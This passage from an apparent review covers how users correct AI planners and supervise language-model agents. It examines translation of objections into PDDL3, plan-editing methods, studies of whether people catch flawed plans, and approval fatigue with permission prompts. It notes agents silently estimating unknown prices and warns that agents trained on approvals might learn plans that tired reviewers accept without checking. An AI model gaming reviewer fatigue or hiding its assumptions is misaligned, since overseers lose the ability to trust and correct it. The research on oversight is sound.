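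The user sees a list of the plan's steps and types an objection, such as "Don't remove any underwater debris". The system then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the objection using the names of objects in the planner's model. Here it produces two requirements, because the model contains two pieces of underwater debris and each must stay where it is at all times.
2. GPT-4 translates each requirement into a PDDL3 constraint. A constraint combines a fact, such as "debris 1 is at waypoint b", with an operator for when the fact must be true, such as "always", "sometime" or "at end". It can also contain "not".
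3. Because the translation is often wrong, the program creates 20 variants of it by making random changes. It may add or drop a constraint, negate one, replace "always" with "sometime", or swap one object for another.
4. The planner makes a plan for each variant.
5. A neural network reads each plan and estimates which of the user's objections it respects. The variant's score is the share of objections respected.
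6. The program keeps the 10 best variants and creates 10 new ones by combining constraints from existing variants and making more random changes. It stops when a plan gets a perfect score, or after three rounds.

Steps 3 to 6 are a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The planner keeps its original goal throughout, so a bad translation can't replace the task.

### How often the translation is wrong

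In the first test of PlanCritic, participants put six kinds of request into their own words. The full system satisfied 15 of 20 requests, and GPT-4's translation alone satisfied 11. For a larger test, Burns and colleagues had a language model reword nine requests into 277 versions. The full system produced a correct plan for 48% of these, compared with 32% for GPT-4 alone. In a second domain, where satellites take measurements, the figures were 34% and 6%. The search helped, but in these last two tests most requests still didn't lead to a correct plan.

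The search also caused some large losses that the average does not show. For the request that the scouting vessel reach the end point before the debris vessel moves, the search raised the number of correct plans from 16 to 30 out of 30. For the request that all vessels finish at the ship dock, it lowered the number from 28 to 3. Over the 277 requests, the search corrected 76 of GPT-4's 187 failures but turned 34 of its 90 successes into failures.

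One cause is the neural network, which was right only 75% of the time on validation data. It tended to accept plans that were almost right, such as one that removed only one of two pieces of debris. Another possible cause is that the search starts from randomly altered copies of GPT-4's translation, so the candidates may not include a correct translation. Adding the unaltered translation would be an easy fix, but the network would still have to rank it first.

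For side effects, the most important constraints are "always" and "at end", which correspond roughly to Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb and restore. These two operators accounted for 54% of the cases where the search found no satisfactory plan and 66% of those where the network wrongly accepted one. The paper doesn't report how common the two operators were overall, so they may not be harder than the others. But a new plan may still disturb something the user asked the system to leave alone, because the planner guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formal constraint, which may not be what the user meant.

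Later work has the same problem. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) concludes that language models can write planning files that a planner accepts and solves, but that it is still uncertain whether the files match what people want. Favier, La and colleagues (2025) also translate users' requests into PDDL3, after breaking them down into more explicit constraints. Their system then shows the user a simulation of the new plan, so someone who can't read PDDL3 may still notice from what the vehicles or robots do that the translation is bad.

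Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested how adding a one-sentence constraint to a task affects language models' planning. They wrote 100 constraints for a block-stacking task and 100 for a search through a house. The models either wrote the plan themselves or translated the task and constraint into a formal language for a solver. Adding a constraint often halved the share of correct plans, and even Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, lost around 30%.

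PDDL3 did worse than the older version of the language, although it has operators made for such rules. The models made more syntax errors in PDDL3, probably because they had seen fewer examples of it in training. PDDL3 did worst on state constraints, such as a limit on stack height throughout the plan. A rule that a vase must stay intact is also a state constraint. When the models could revise their output after error messages, most of the remaining mistakes were about meaning, which error messages can't reveal.

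Newer models probably translate better, but a low error rate would make users less likely to check. As a precaution, a system could show the user its rewording of the requirement before it plans, such as "both pieces of debris stay where they are at all times", since most people can judge that sentence but not the formula.

### Proposing a different action

A user may find it easier to point at a step and suggest another than to state a rule. In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) developed a method that lets the user replace an action in the plan with any other action possible at that point. The planner then builds a new plan around the replacement, and the user compares the two plans.

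Their example comes from DriverLog, a standard planning domain. Two packages at location A have to go to B and C, and two trucks and two drivers are available. The original plan uses both trucks and takes 62 time units. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so they replace "load package 1 into truck 2" with "load package 1 into truck 1", which already holds package 2.

The result depends on how the planner uses this suggestion:

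- If it plans again from the start and only has to include the suggested action somewhere, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. Requiring the action within a certain time window gives the same plan.
- If it keeps the original plan up to the suggested action and replans the rest, one truck delivers both packages in 104 time units. The planner has to forbid the opposite action here, or it could unload package 1 at once and return to the original plan.
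- It can also plan the part after the suggested action, work out what must be true for that part to succeed, and then plan the beginning again.

The last option, replanning the beginning too, matters when the original beginning no longer makes sense. Suppose the second driver starts far away and has to walk. If the planner keeps the original beginning, truck 1 waits for that driver and the deliveries take 186 time units. If it replans the beginning, the first driver takes truck 1 and the deliveries take 104 time units.

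The comparison shows users what they would give up to avoid a side effect. Keeping a truck free takes 42 extra time units, and the user can decide whether that is worth it. This would also be a good way to choose the slack in the methods that learn penalties, where users otherwise have to name a number without seeing its effect. However, a suggested action doesn't always express the user's reason. "Load package 1 into truck 1" doesn't include the goal of keeping truck 2 free, so the planner could satisfy it by swapping the packages. Borgo and colleagues leave identifying the relevant context to future work.

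The planner can also offer several plans at the start, as Klassen and colleagues suggested for effects that the model can't represent. Borgo and colleagues mention two existing approaches, one that generates deliberately diverse plans and one that generates the k best plans. The k best plans may all have the same side effect, because small variations of the best plan often score nearly as well. In the room with the switch, the robot could offer many slightly different paths across the carpet. A useful selection would need plans that change different things, such as one that dirties the carpet, one that moves a box and one that only opens door d2. Borgo and colleagues also note that offering more plans doesn't explain why the planner preferred a particular one.

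### Whether people notice what is wrong with a plan

All these methods depend on the user spotting the problem. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans written by a language-model agent. The 248 participants, recruited online, used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. One group could edit the plan, another could correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

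The table shows how many participants trusted each plan in the two groups that could not edit it, and how the plan's quality, on a scale of 1 to 5, changed when the other two groups edited it. The last two columns compare the group that could do neither with the group that could do both. Each range covers two groups.

| Task | Original quality | Trusted the plan | Quality after editing | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, both kinds |
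|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3.0 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Participants trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. Their edits slightly improved the worst plan but damaged all three correct plans, and lowered quality on average. Involving them in both stages raised the average share of correct results only from 54% to 56% and increased their mental workload.

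The trip task shows that approving a plan isn't enough. The plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who checked its actions could correct this. In the currency task, one step of the plan contained two transactions and the assistant carried out only one, so participants had to fix the plan itself.

These were failures to do the task properly, not side effects. Participants could check for such failures by comparing each plan with the written task. Side effects are probably harder to notice, because the task wouldn't mention them. However, no real money was at stake, and people may be more careful with their own credit cards.

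Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied twelve employees of a large technology company who use agents at work. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, shows users its plan so they can edit it, and records every step. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

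In a second study, also with 12 people, participants judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with citations linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that a list of steps may be a poor way to reveal errors.

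People do catch some problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined manipulative websites, which use hidden terms or preselected options to lead people into things they didn't want. These resemble side effects because the user gets something unwanted along with what they asked for. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, largely because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. However, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions as a result.

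Experience also seems to affect how noticeable people think a failure is. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who considered a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it less noticeable than people who had. People may also not realise that they have stopped checking. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 users could describe lapses in their oversight, but they didn't necessarily recognise a lapse at the time.

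Software developers use shortcuts to cope with the amount of material. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. This works for the behaviour the tests cover, but an agent that deletes an unrelated folder along the way can still pass all of them.

### Permission prompts and fatigue

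Coding agents often ask for permission many times in one session. The share of prompts that users approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. If 95 of 100 proposed actions are harmless, an attentive user approves 95%, while a user who clicks without reading approves 100%, including the five harmful actions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest better measures. An organisation could track whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors are the more direct test, because reviewers may get faster through practice. Both methods involve monitoring staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to evaluate performance.

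Their paper argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising. Users have to pursue their own task while judging the agent's actions from more text than they can read. After approving many prompts in a row, they stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. If developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept.

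Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- *The effects are small, and people will adapt, as they did to search engines.* They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt.
- *Better explanations and records will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust an agent more just because it provides one. No interface can prevent the tiredness that comes from long sessions.
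- *Well-aligned agents won't need supervision.* They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human ratings can't replace oversight if the raters no longer check carefully.

The paper's answer about explanations is the best supported, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same thing with the records that agents produce. Its answer about adaptation is weaker, because this is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports and from other activities, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. People who approve agents' actions could plausibly lose skill, but showing this would take a study lasting months.

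### Designs that ask less of the reviewer

A planner could show the user a plan's predicted changes instead of its steps. With a complete model, it can predict those changes exactly. In the switch room, the user would read "carpet: dirty" instead of a series of moves.

The closest test is the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which 12 people used a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also considerably more confident that the agent was right. These results are discouraging, but they may not apply to judging side effects, because the tasks were questions with right and wrong answers. Someone who can't tell whether a ticket price is correct may still know at once that they don't want a dirty carpet.

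Another option is to interrupt the user only before actions that can't be undone. Magentic-UI does this, and EffectWorld's rules require it. Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Kovalenko and Redchych measured whether people catch more harmful actions when they see fewer prompts, though fatigue from frequent prompts is a reason to expect that they would. User comments suggest two problems with this option. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people were frustrated when an agent asked before placing an order but chose among several valid options without consulting them. Magentic-UI's users wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, which the contrastive method allows.

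Like relative reachability, the rule also misses harmful changes that are easy to reverse, such as opening the door that keeps the cat in.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents finish a unit of work and then present all its changes together, but they do not test this design. It suits code edits, which a user can reject afterwards, but not payments or emails. An agent could therefore ask before each irreversible action and list the reversible changes at the end. However, a reversible change might still cause harm before the user sees the list. For example, if the agent leaves a door open, the cat might get out before the user can close it.
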